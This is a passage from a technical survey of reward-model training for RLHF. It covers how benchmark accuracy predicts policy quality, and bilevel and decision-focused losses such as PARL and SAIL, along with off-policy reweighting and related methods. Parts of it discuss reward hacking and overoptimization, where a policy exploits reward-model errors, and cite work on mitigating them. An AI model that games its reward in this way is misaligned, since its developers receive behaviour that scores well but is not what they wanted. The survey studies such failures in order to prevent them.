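Fidelity remains the better predictor on all three test sets, but most of its advantage comes from one reward model. The other six are two untrained Qwen3 models and four versions that Lai and colleagues trained, so they are much more alike than the reward models a developer would normally compare. The result shows that accuracy can miss a serious fault, but not that it is usually a weak predictor for this kind of judge.

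### Training judges on their reasons

R-Align is also a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning for generative judges, the judge receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. With R-Align, it receives the reward only if the verdict is right and a second language model finds that the judge's reasons match the reference explanation.

Training judges on verdicts alone made their reasons worse in some cases. It raised the 14B judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3% and fidelity to 54.0%.

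Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to one written beforehand by another model, and −1 when the judge did not or when the policy's answer was much longer than the other model's. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

| Judge | Policy's average, 8B judge | Policy's average, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
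| No extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

With each size of judge, R-Align produced a policy about two points better than training on verdicts did. Most of the advantage came from WildBench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general conversation that also use language models as judges. After R-Align, most mathematics and science results were still below the starting policy's, and with the 8B judge, the instruction-following score fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

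R-Align's judge also learned from a stronger model's explanations, which the method it beat didn't use, so the experiment doesn't show what a better loss could achieve with the same preference labels. But training on verdicts alone raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, and the judge still produced a slightly worse policy than it had before this training.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse writer

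In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar reversal in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs, and they then used its verdicts as the ground truth for smaller judges.

The study trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some wrote out their reasoning and learned by reinforcement learning, while others gave only a verdict and learned by imitating correct verdicts. The study then trained policies with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of responses at each step and the judge picks the better one.

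The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges led to better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. The policy's chess-style rating, based on the large judge's verdicts, peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge.

Training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the trained judge was better at its peak than one trained with the untrained judge, but then got worse. After 460 steps its rating was 501, compared with 542 for the other policy. Whether the more accurate judge produced the better policy therefore depended on when policy training stopped. In one experiment, a partly trained reasoning judge produced a better policy than the fully trained, more accurate version.

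Using the large judge as the ground truth may favor the verdict-only judges. The large judge also gave only verdicts and learned them by imitation, so its mistakes may resemble theirs. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different judge as the ground truth, but the result was inconclusive.

Taken together with the work on R-Align, these results don't show that written reasoning makes a judge bad for training policies. The reasoning judges in the writing experiment were rewarded for their verdicts, and Lai and colleagues found that this kind of training increased the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons in five of six comparisons. The same may have happened with the stories, but Raychev and colleagues did not check the judges' reasons.

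### Preferences that differ from person to person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It pairs answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets the user's personal requirements. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly about 75% of the time without seeing the user's history, and at least 97% of the time when given the requirements.

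One benchmark paper tested six reward models with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and a larger language model judged how well the policy's answers met each user's requirements. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, although the paper describes it as strong. With six reward models, the correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The paper defends its rankings on the grounds that each accuracy score comes from about a thousand pairs, which makes the individual scores precise but still leaves only six reward models to compare.

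The least accurate reward model, internlm2-1.8b, produced the second-best policy with both best-of-16 and PPO. In best-of-16, all six reward models raised the average score from the original policy's 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23. With PPO, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, and two policies scored below the original. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty in PPO, so overoptimization may have affected those results more than differences in how well the reward models captured users' preferences.

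### Why the correlations differ

The next table collects the main results. It also includes *ToolRM* (2025), which tested a benchmark for judging whether a language model calls software tools correctly.

| Study | Benchmark | Optimizer | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| *ToolRM* | FC-RewardBench | Best-of-32 | 11 | 0.84 |
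| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (rank) |
| Frick and colleagues | PPE human preferences | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CARB | GRPO | 17 | at least 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three weakest |
| Lai and colleagues | HelpSteer3 accuracy | PPO | 7 | 0.37 |
| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (rank) |

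The optimizer accounts for much of the difference. Best-of-n is almost the same task as an accuracy benchmark, especially one like RewardBench 2, where the reward model picks the best of four responses. The DPO experiment was similar, because each reward model only ranked 16 responses from the original policy. With PPO and GRPO, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, as do the new responses that appear during training. The clearest evidence comes from the 14 usable reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment, whose benchmark scores correlated at 0.66 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results.

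Any benchmark's scores correlate more strongly with policy quality when the reward models tested vary widely in quality, because it is easy to predict that a reward model trained on flipped labels will do worse than a good one. Developers usually choose among a few strong candidates, so the correlation within that group matters more to them, and it is often much lower.

Benchmarks also predict policy quality better when they resemble the intended use. The strongest example is the contrast between CARB and M-RewardBench, where only the benchmark changed and the reward models and policies stayed the same. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a poor predictor for Shang and colleagues, who trained their policies on other prompts. The advantage isn't always large. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling conversations had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench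 2.

Most of these studies tested too few reward models to estimate the correlation precisely. The correlation of 0.77 in the DPO experiment comes from nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.95. The 0.77 is also probably somewhat too high, because it was among the highest of the many correlations that Frick and colleagues calculated. For the 113 reward models tested with best-of-16, the plausible range is only 0.82 to 0.91. Estimating a true correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.2 would take roughly 40 reward models, each with its own policy training run, but the largest reinforcement learning experiments in the table used 17.

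## Deriving a reward-model loss from policy quality

Benchmark scores poorly predict which of several decent reward models will produce the best policy under PPO. Operations researchers would respond by building the policy into the training loss. This requires knowing how a change in the reward model changes the policy, and how the new policy changes the true reward. Both effects have simple formulas for best-of-2 and for KL-penalized training, but the formulas contain the true reward, which nobody can observe.

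### What a wrong order costs

In best-of-2, the developer samples two responses and keeps the one with the higher score, much as the dispatcher picks one of two roads. A correct order costs nothing, and a wrong order costs the difference between the two true rewards:

decision loss = average of [ true gap × (1 if the order is wrong, 0 if it is right) ]

If every pair has the same true gap, all mistakes are equally bad, and this is the error rate times a constant. Minimizing it then means maximizing ranking accuracy, so plain accuracy is the right objective for best-of-2.

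Accuracy on individual votes already gives some extra weight to more serious mistakes. If people vote as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and the true gap between two responses is 1, 73% of them prefer the better response. A reward model that ranks the pair correctly matches 73% of the votes, and one that ranks it incorrectly matches 27%, so the mistake lowers accuracy on that pair by 46 points. The drop is about 90 points when the gap is 3 and nearly 100 when it is 9, so the weight grows with the gap at first and then levels off. Developers lose this weighting if they replace the votes with the majority's choice.

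Like the dispatcher's loss, this loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, so training needs a surrogate such as SPO+, which reaches zero only when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap. The margins in Llama 2's training loss had a similar effect, and Meta later dropped them, which is a discouraging sign for this kind of loss.

### The gradient for a KL-penalized policy

A KL-penalized policy changes smoothly with the scores, so we can differentiate its true value directly. Let φ stand for the reward model's parameters, r_φ for its scores and π_φ for the optimal policy under those scores. When a parameter changes, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate

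( ∇r_φ(y) − average of ∇r_φ ) / β

Here ∇r_φ(y) is the rate at which the parameter changes the score of response y, and the average is over the policy's responses. Making y more likely adds its true reward r\*(y) to the value but also increases the KL penalty. Under the optimal policy, that extra penalty equals r_φ(y) plus a constant. The net benefit of making y more likely is therefore r\*(y) − r_φ(y), again up to a constant. Multiplying the rate by the benefit and averaging over the policy's responses gives

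gradient of true value = Cov( r\* − r_φ, ∇r_φ ) / β

The covariance is positive for a parameter that mainly raises the scores of underrated responses. Model C in the earlier example gave three responses scores of 0, 2.8 and 3 when their true rewards were 0, 1 and 3. If each score is a separate parameter and β is 1, the gradient is 0.02 for the worst response, −0.44 for the middle one and 0.42 for the best. An update would lower the middle score and raise the top one, even though the model already ranks all three responses correctly.

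The KL penalty also removes the flat steps, at least when it is strong enough. Suppose a reward model scores the polite email 1.0 and the rude one 2.0, reversing their true order. A slight increase in the polite email's score changes nothing in best-of-2. With β = 0.5, the policy writes the polite email 12% of the time, and the policy's true value rises at a rate of 0.42 per unit increase in that score. With β = 0.1, the rate is only 0.0009, because the policy writes the polite email about once in 22,000 tries, and someone estimating the gradient from samples would probably never detect the effect.

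The same covariance appears in ordinary regression. Suppose a developer samples responses from the current policy, subtracts the average error on each prompt, and takes a least-squares step toward the true rewards. This step points in the same direction as the gradient above. If the developer repeats such steps with fresh responses from each new policy and the parameters stop moving, the covariance is zero, and no small change to the reward model would improve the policy. This holds even if the reward model is misspecified.

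Bradley–Terry training on pairs from the current policy comes close to this. Its average step is half the covariance when the reward gaps between paired responses are small. It departs from the covariance when the gaps are large, because nearly unanimous votes make the size of a gap hard to estimate. Apart from this, for a KL-penalized policy, training for policy quality differs from training for accuracy mainly in which responses the data contain.

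### Stand-ins for the true reward

Training data in operations research usually include the true cost of every option, at least after the fact. The covariance requires r\* for each response the policy generates, but preference data never contain it. Developers have three main substitutes for r\*.

People can compare fresh pairs of the policy's responses. Their votes provide the information that the Bradley–Terry step needs, but the comparisons go out of date as the policy changes, so people must keep labeling new ones. For some tasks, such as code and mathematics, a program can check the result. A stronger judge, such as a larger language model, can score any response, but the policy then improves only by the judge's standard.

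The last two substitutes weaken the case for having a reward model at all. If a program or a judge is fast and inexpensive enough to score every response, developers can train the policy on those scores directly. A decision-focused reward model is useful only if the better signal is too slow or expensive for policy training, or covers only some of the prompts.

### Learning from one observed cost

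The closest match in operations research is the problem of a dispatcher who chooses a road and learns only how long that road took. Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*. In each round, the predictor draws a random forecast from a learned distribution, a solver finds the best decision for that forecast, and the only feedback is the decision's total objective value.

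The method combines two gradients. The first is a score-function gradient, which makes forecasts more likely if they led to low costs. It is correct on average but noisy, and it makes little use of the solver's information about the problem. The second is the gradient of a standard decision-focused loss, such as SPO+, with estimated costs treated as the true ones. A separate model estimates the full list of costs by least squares from the totals observed so far.

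The estimates can be biased, but the true average costs minimize the expected squared error whatever decisions the policy makes, as long as the cost model can represent those costs. The individual costs can be told apart only if the policy tries enough different decisions.

Benslimane and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with 30 repeats. The table shows total regret in thousands. The last row shows linear Thompson sampling for comparison, which fits a model to predict costs accurately and explores by sampling from the model's remaining uncertainty.

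| Method | Choosing 2 of 15 items | Shortest path | Pricing | Energy scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function gradient only | 400 | 1,810 | 85.5 | 160,000 |
| Estimated costs only | 199 | 1,580 | 70.2 | 35,000 |
| Both | 168 | 1,500 | 70.0 | 38,500 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 179 | 1,450 | 72.9 | 55,000 |

Most of the benefit came from the estimated costs. Using the observed total alone was the worst choice on every task, and adding it to the estimates helped on only two. The combined method clearly outperformed Thompson sampling in pricing and energy scheduling, while the differences on the other two tasks were within the range of chance. The combined method's regret also fell when the dispatcher could see the cost of each part of the decision, by 26% to 58% on the three simulated tasks and by about 39% in energy scheduling.

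In RLHF, the model that estimates the costs would be a second reward model, trained for accuracy. Decision-focused training with partial feedback therefore still needs an accurate reward model, which it uses to train the other one. This makes most sense when the accurate model is too large to run throughout policy training.

### Training the reward model through the policy

Most work on reward models uses a bilevel formulation instead. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, start from the fact that the reward model determines the policy, and the policy determines which behavior people get to compare. Earlier methods also collected comparisons in rounds, but treated each round as fixed data when they updated the reward model. PARL's update includes the effect of the reward model on the comparisons themselves:

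1. Train the policy for a set number of policy gradient steps on the current reward model.
2. Let this policy attempt the task, and collect preferences between pairs of attempts.
3. Compute the usual Bradley–Terry gradient on those pairs.
4. Add a term for how a change in the reward model would alter the policy, and so the attempts it makes.
5. Update the reward model and start again.

The fourth step uses the zero-gradient condition that Wang, Shah and colleagues used to train predictors through a policy, and it involves the same enormous matrix of second derivatives. The convergence proof assumes that the developer knows these derivatives exactly and that each reward model has a single best policy.

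Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on a simulated walking robot and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences and made some mistakes on purpose. Averaged over five runs, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods and performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. After half a million steps, the robot trained with PARL could open the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE, a leading earlier method, got stuck.

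Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, eliminate the matrix. They add an entropy term to the inner problem, which gives the best policy a known exponential form, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. For a task with a single step, the extra term in the gradient becomes

Cov( log-likelihood of the preferences, ∇r_φ ) / temperature

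This has the same structure as the gradient of true value, with the likelihood in place of the true reward and the temperature in place of β. In longer tasks, the method also has to estimate how each action affects later values of ∇r_φ. That requires predicting one number per reward-model parameter, which would be demanding for a large reward model.

Their main result is a guarantee about how much data the method needs. Halving the target for the squared outer gradient takes about four times as many samples, compared with eight times for the best earlier method. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes language models with another method that doesn't use second derivatives.

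The outer level can also use good examples instead of comparisons. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) look for the reward that makes a model trained by policy gradient assign the highest likelihood to a dataset. They solve the problem exactly for data with normally distributed noise, using a reward that penalizes squared distance from the observed value. The best penalty weight is inversely proportional to the noise variance. Where no formula applies, they alternate between 50 steps of policy training and one update of the reward. In a test with a single reward parameter, 100 reward updates brought the parameter close to its theoretical optimum.

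Their results were mixed on a simulated running robot, where the task was to predict the robot's next state from data collected by three different policies. The bilevel method cut the squared error by between a half and two thirds compared with ordinary maximum likelihood training, for example from 4.25 to 1.90 on the first dataset. But a plain squared-distance reward, with no bilevel tuning, reached 1.99. Ordinary training also achieved clearly better likelihood, which the outer level was set up to maximize, on all three datasets. Benechehab and colleagues left open whether the learned models would help a robot choose better actions.

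Some developers can measure the outcome they care about but can't differentiate it. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search for this case. In each generation, the search generates several sets of reward parameters, and PPO trains a policy on each. The policies then run in separate validation environments, which return only the total true reward. The search moves toward the parameters whose policies earned the most reward, and training in the next generation starts from the best policy rather than from scratch.

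On simulated control tasks, this method beat ordinary PPO in environments that neither level had seen, and did about as well as training directly on the training and validation environments together. Its outer goal is the true return, so it optimizes policy quality in the sense discussed here. But it requires a policy training run for every candidate reward. If each run took 20 to 27 GPU-hours, as a small language-model run does, ten candidates per generation over ten generations would take 2,000 to 2,700 GPU-hours. Evolutionary search also works poorly with large numbers of parameters, so it might suit choosing a few weights for combining existing rewards, but not training a whole reward model.

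### SAIL replaces the reward model with the policy

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, argue that the matrix calculation in PARL is infeasible for models with billions of parameters. They avoid it by solving the optimal policy's formula for the reward, as in the derivation of the regret formula. The reward is then β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when we subtract one score from another. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

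loss = −log σ( β log[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ] − β log[ π(b) / π_ref(b) ] )

Here *a* is the response the labeler preferred. The expression is the DPO loss, which developers normally apply to a fixed dataset. In SAIL, the policy itself generates the pairs, so two levels of optimization become one. The gradient has the usual DPO term and a second term for how changes in the policy affect the pairs it generates.

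Ding and colleagues tested three versions. In one, the policy relabels pairs from the dataset. In another, it writes new responses and labels them itself. In the last, it writes new responses and a separate reward model labels them. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to DPO's win rate.

| Policy | Relabels dataset pairs | Writes and labels new responses | Writes new responses, reward model labels them |
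|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | +3.9 | +11.6 | +11.4 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | +6.7 | +12.5 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | −2.7 | +11.3 | +8.1 |
| Extra training time (Qwen) | 12% | 86% | 189% |

The version that labels its own responses did best, even though those labels come from the policy's current estimates of what people want and add no new information about it. At least part of the gain must therefore come from something other than learning more about the true reward, such as training on a wider range of responses.

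In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran SAIL themselves and got much smaller gains. With Llama-3-8B, SAIL's win rate was 23%, compared with 22% for DPO. They prove, for a simplified policy with fixed features, that SAIL's objective is guaranteed to be well behaved only near the starting policy. To address this, they add a penalty on the reverse KL divergence, which grows when the policy stops giving responses that the reference policy gives. The penalty raised the win rate to 34% with Llama-3 and from 15% to 30% with Phi-3. However, plain SAIL had a slightly higher average score from GPT-4 on Phi-3.

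A more basic problem is that SAIL's objective isn't policy quality. Its outer level measures how well the reward model predicts preferences between the policy's own outputs, as do the outer levels of PARL and of Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal's method. Suppose a prompt has a good response worth 3 and a bad one worth 0, the reference policy produces each half the time, and β is 1. With unlimited votes on a fixed set of pairs, Bradley–Terry training finds the true gap of 3, and the policy produces the good response 95% of the time.

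Under SAIL's full objective, the average loss at that gap is 0.65, because most of the policy's pairs are now two good responses, and votes between those are equally likely to go either way. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is about 1.2 and the policy writes the good response only 76% of the time. Ding and colleagues note that the extra gradient term favors pairs that are as different as possible, which they regard as useful exploration. In this example, the term makes the policy worse than ordinary training would. The damage was probably limited in their experiments because they gave the term a small coefficient and took most of the pairs from the dataset.

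Two later methods guard against errors in the judge's labels without changing what the objective measures. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) minimizes SAIL's loss under the worst judge within a set distance of the assumed one. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends SAIL to ranked lists and mixes the loss on the observed ranking with the loss on the worst possible one. That worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's current order, so a program can find it by sorting.

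### Whether the reward model is still needed

SAIL's derivation supports an objection to training reward models for policy quality. Under a KL penalty, reward functions and policies correspond one to one, up to a constant for each prompt. Training a fully flexible reward model for policy quality is therefore the same as training the policy itself for quality, with an extra step.

The best reply is that a reward model can score responses to prompts for which nobody has collected preferences. InstructGPT's developers, for example, used a separate set of prompts for reinforcement learning. Recognizing a polite email is easier than writing one, so a reward model may learn politeness from fewer labels than a policy would need. The equivalence holds for each prompt separately, so it doesn't imply that a reward model and a policy generalize to new prompts in the same way.

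The experiments with SAIL bear on this only indirectly, since the separate reward model scored new responses to old prompts. With Llama-3, that version scored highest on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (8.61, versus 8.33 for the self-labeling version), but with Phi-3 it did worse than the self-labeling version. The evolutionary search is a better precedent. It trained policies in one set of environments and chose the reward based on results in another. The resulting policies did well in environments outside both sets. A developer could likewise train the policy on unlabeled prompts and adjust the reward model based on the results on labeled ones. The reward model would then do something that direct preference training can't. Nobody has shown that this works for language models at a reasonable cost.

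### A score fitted to one policy

The covariance gives a response no weight if the policy never writes it. This focuses a reward model's limited capacity on errors that affect the current policy, but leaves other errors in place. Suppose a reward model overrates a bad response by 5 points relative to all the others, and the policy's starting model writes it once in a million times. With β = 1, the trained policy writes it about once in 7,000 times, so decision-focused training would do little to correct the score. If developers reuse the reward model with a starting model that writes the response 10% of the time, the new policy will write it 94% of the time. Lowering β, or switching to best-of-n with a large n, can expose the same kind of error.

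The gradient also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy. A reward model tuned to a short PPO run might do better with scores that speed up learning, such as a very low score for a mediocre response on which the policy would otherwise stall. Those scores could do harm in a longer run.

Such departures from the truth make a reward model harder to check. A score gap from ordinary Bradley–Terry training is a prediction about votes, so developers can test it against people's judgments before they train any policy. In the example of the good and bad responses, SAIL's objective produces a gap that predicts 76% of votes for the good response, but the real share is 95%. Decision-focused training with the true reward would avoid this if the reward model were flexible enough, because only the true gaps give zero regret under a KL penalty. With a limited reward model, some gaps might have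 to be wrong to get a better policy. A reviewer who found a mediocre answer scored far too low couldn't tell whether the score was a helpful distortion or an error that the next policy will exploit.

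## Fitting the reward model to the policy without a decision loss

For a KL-penalized policy, a loss built around policy quality differs from the Bradley–Terry loss mainly in which responses it counts. Developers can therefore keep the usual loss and change the data, or change how the policy uses the scores. Neither approach requires differentiating through policy training, so researchers have been able to test both on language models. But many of the experiments change several things at once, so a gain that seems to come from a better reward model can have another cause.

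### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The most direct method is to sample pairs of responses from the policy, have people compare them, and fit the reward model to the results. Razin and colleagues tested this in their main experiment with five trained reward models that differed only in the share of pairs that came from the initial policy. The model trained on no such pairs produced the worst policy and the one trained on half produced the best, so the gain came from the data.

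Retraining a reward model on fresh responses doesn't help much if their labels add no information. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested an earlier method, RLP-SPG, which samples responses from the current policy, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. When Pythia-1B was trained to summarize Reddit posts, its win rate against reference summaries was 57% with RLP-SPG and 63% with ordinary PPO. With two base models on each of two tasks, summarization and chat, RLP-SPG beat PPO in only one of the four cases.

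One way to reduce labeling is to request labels only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that compares two responses directly and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. During policy training, the reward model compared four responses to each prompt in pairs. If a pair was too far from the training data, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judged it instead.

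Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 89.1%. In policy training, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with no outside judgments, 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random pairs. These differences are small. With fewer random pairs, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no outside judgments. Better judgments should hardly do harm, so the results probably vary by at least a point by chance. Any gain came from better labels, because the reward model didn't change. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the newly judged pairs to its training data as a next step.

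### Reweighting old comparisons

Importance weighting needs neither new responses nor new labels. Each old pair gets a weight that shows how much likelier the current policy is to write it than the policy that originally did:

weight = [ π(a) / π_old(a) ] × [ π(b) / π_old(b) ]

The reward model then minimizes the weighted Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose a policy used to write polite and rude emails equally often and now writes polite ones 90% of the time. A pair of polite emails gets a weight of 3.24, a mixed pair 0.36 and a pair of rude ones 0.04. The reward model therefore learns mostly to distinguish between polite emails, which is what matters for improving the policy now.

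With unlimited data, this produces the same reward model as fresh labels would. It helps only if the reward model is misspecified, since a model that could represent everyone's preferences would fit the old and new pairs equally well. With limited data, the error bound grows with the largest weight, and weights for long texts can be very large. If the policy has made every token of a 50-token summary 10% more likely, the summary is 117 times as likely, and a pair of such summaries has a weight of nearly 14,000.

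*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* controls this by capping large weights and raising the weights to the power of 0.001. The exponent alone turns a weight of 14,000 into 1.01 and a weight of a million into 1.014, so most pairs end up with nearly equal weights. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy, instead of the original one, after each round of training. On the summarization task, the full method raised Pythia-1B's average win rate over three runs from 62.9% to 73.6%. Separate single runs show where the gain came from.

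| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value function and optimizer state reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The other third may come from the weights, from refitting the reward model, or from chance. Varying the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 moved the win rate between 70% and 74%, with no clear trend. The paper's ablations don't include a reward model refitted with equal weights, which would separate the effect of the weights from that of refitting.

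The paper reports ranking accuracy for its two-dimensional toy problem, where unflattened weights made the reward model accurate again near the current policy. The policy then kept improving after ordinary PPO had stalled. For the main language-model results, the paper reports win rates and scores but not the reward models' accuracy.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) later got a similar gain without any weights. They trained Pythia-1B on the same kind of summaries and only moved the KL reference at intervals, and the win rate rose from 62% to 78%. They used GRPO instead of PPO, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the optimizer was responsible for most of the earlier improvement too.

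### Training the reward model alongside the policy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, update the reward model throughout policy training. Unlike bilevel methods, theirs doesn't calculate how the reward model will change the policy. It simply keeps training the reward model on whatever the policy does. Most of their tasks take many steps, such as operating a computer or playing a text-based game. A generative reward model judges each step three times as good (+1) or bad (−1), and a program checks whether the task succeeded (+1) or failed (−1). The policy's reward for a step is

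outcome + average of the three judgments

The reward model's reward for each judgment is then the step's reward multiplied by that judgment. Suppose it judges a step good twice and bad once. If the task succeeds, the step's reward is 1.33, so each "good" judgment receives 1.33 and the "bad" one receives −1.33. If the task fails, the step's reward is −0.67, so each "good" judgment receives −0.67 and the "bad" one receives 0.67. The average judgment can't outweigh the outcome, so the reward model learns mainly to predict whether the policy will succeed.

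The system can also rewrite tasks that are too easy or too hard for the policy. The table shows the policy's success rate, with the reward model's accuracy in brackets. For the first two tasks, accuracy means agreement with a stronger model's judgments of each step. For coding, the reward model writes tests, and accuracy is the share of these tests that are correct.

| What changes during training | Computer use | Text games | Coding (LiveBench) |
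|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% (86.0%) | 39.0% (47.0%) | 31.3% (27.8%) |
| Policy | 48.3% (86.0%) | 51.1% (47.0%) | 38.8% (27.8%) |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6% (88.7%) | 55.6% (52.4%) | 40.0% (73.3%) |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% (91.3%) | 60.2% (56.4%) | 43.2% (78.9%) |

Training the reward model improved both its accuracy and the policy, but the two gains weren't proportional. In coding, the share of correct tests rose by 45 points, while the policy gained only 1.2 points. In computer use, the policy gained 1.3 points, or about three of the 230 tasks. Rewriting the tasks helped the policy at least as much as training the reward model did, but it also improved the reward model, which may explain some of the benefit.

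On computer tasks, the trained reward model's judgments alone were a better training signal than the final outcomes alone. The judgments give feedback on every step, which seems to have made up for their errors. But the reward model had itself learned from program-checked outcomes, so the experiments don't show that joint training would work for helpfulness or tact, which a program can't check.

### Adding noise to the scores

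*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the scores rather than the model that produces them. When a program gives every answer a 0 or a 1, all the answers to a prompt often get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. ReDit adds a small random number with an average of zero to each reward. Wei and colleagues justify this with the theorem that low reward variance slows training.

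The theorem doesn't fully explain why noise would help. It concerns differences in reward between responses, whereas the noise doesn't depend on what a response contains. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it can't make a flat objective steeper, though it can make individual updates larger. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so if eight correct answers differ only by noise, even tiny noise becomes a full-sized update in a random direction. These updates cancel out on average, but they may push the policy to try different answers.

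ReDit adds noise to the reward. In experiments mainly on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, it matched ordinary GRPO after about a tenth of the training steps, and did about 4% better with similar training time. The reward was an exact check instead of a learned model, so there was no reward model accuracy to compare. The gain came from how the optimizer responds to tied rewards, so it doesn't show that noise would improve a learned reward model, whose scores rarely tie.

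### Scoring unfinished responses

An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the end of a response, so its scores partway through are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss to make these earlier scores meaningful. One is the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between neighboring tokens' scores. Both penalties adjust only the earlier score in each pair, so they don't directly pull the final score toward the noisy ones before it.

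The score that minimizes these penalties is the expected final score given the response so far. In one example, a model lists Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 instead of 8. The new reward model's score drops sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers as the model gets later numbers right.

This work compares two reward-model losses on the same preference pairs and reports both accuracy and policy quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, the reward model trained with the ordinary loss ranked 92.6% of pairs correctly when it saw complete responses, and the one trained with the new loss ranked 92.5% correctly. When they saw only the first half of each response, accuracy was 51.1% with the ordinary loss and 84.7% with the new one. But after PPO, a judge model preferred the two resulting policies about equally often, choosing the new-loss policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary-loss policy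 in 34.3%.

The benefit was lower memory use and faster training. PPO usually trains a separate value model to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, and the new reward model can also do this. Using one frozen model for both cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. The judge's comparison used a version with a small trainable addition, while Nikulkov checked the frozen version with reward model scores. RLOO and GRPO don't use a value model, so developers who train with them wouldn't get these savings.

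The added penalties don't account for how the finished reward model will change the policy, so the tie provides little evidence about a loss designed for policy quality. It does show that one kind of accuracy can improve a lot without making the policy better.

### Penalizing steep rewards

The remaining methods accept that the reward model makes errors and change the optimizer to allow for them. Ideally, Ackermann and colleagues would subtract the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses from the policy's objective. The policy would then avoid responses that the reward model judges badly. But measuring that loss takes fresh comparisons, so they use a substitute that needs no labels:

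maximize: average score − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

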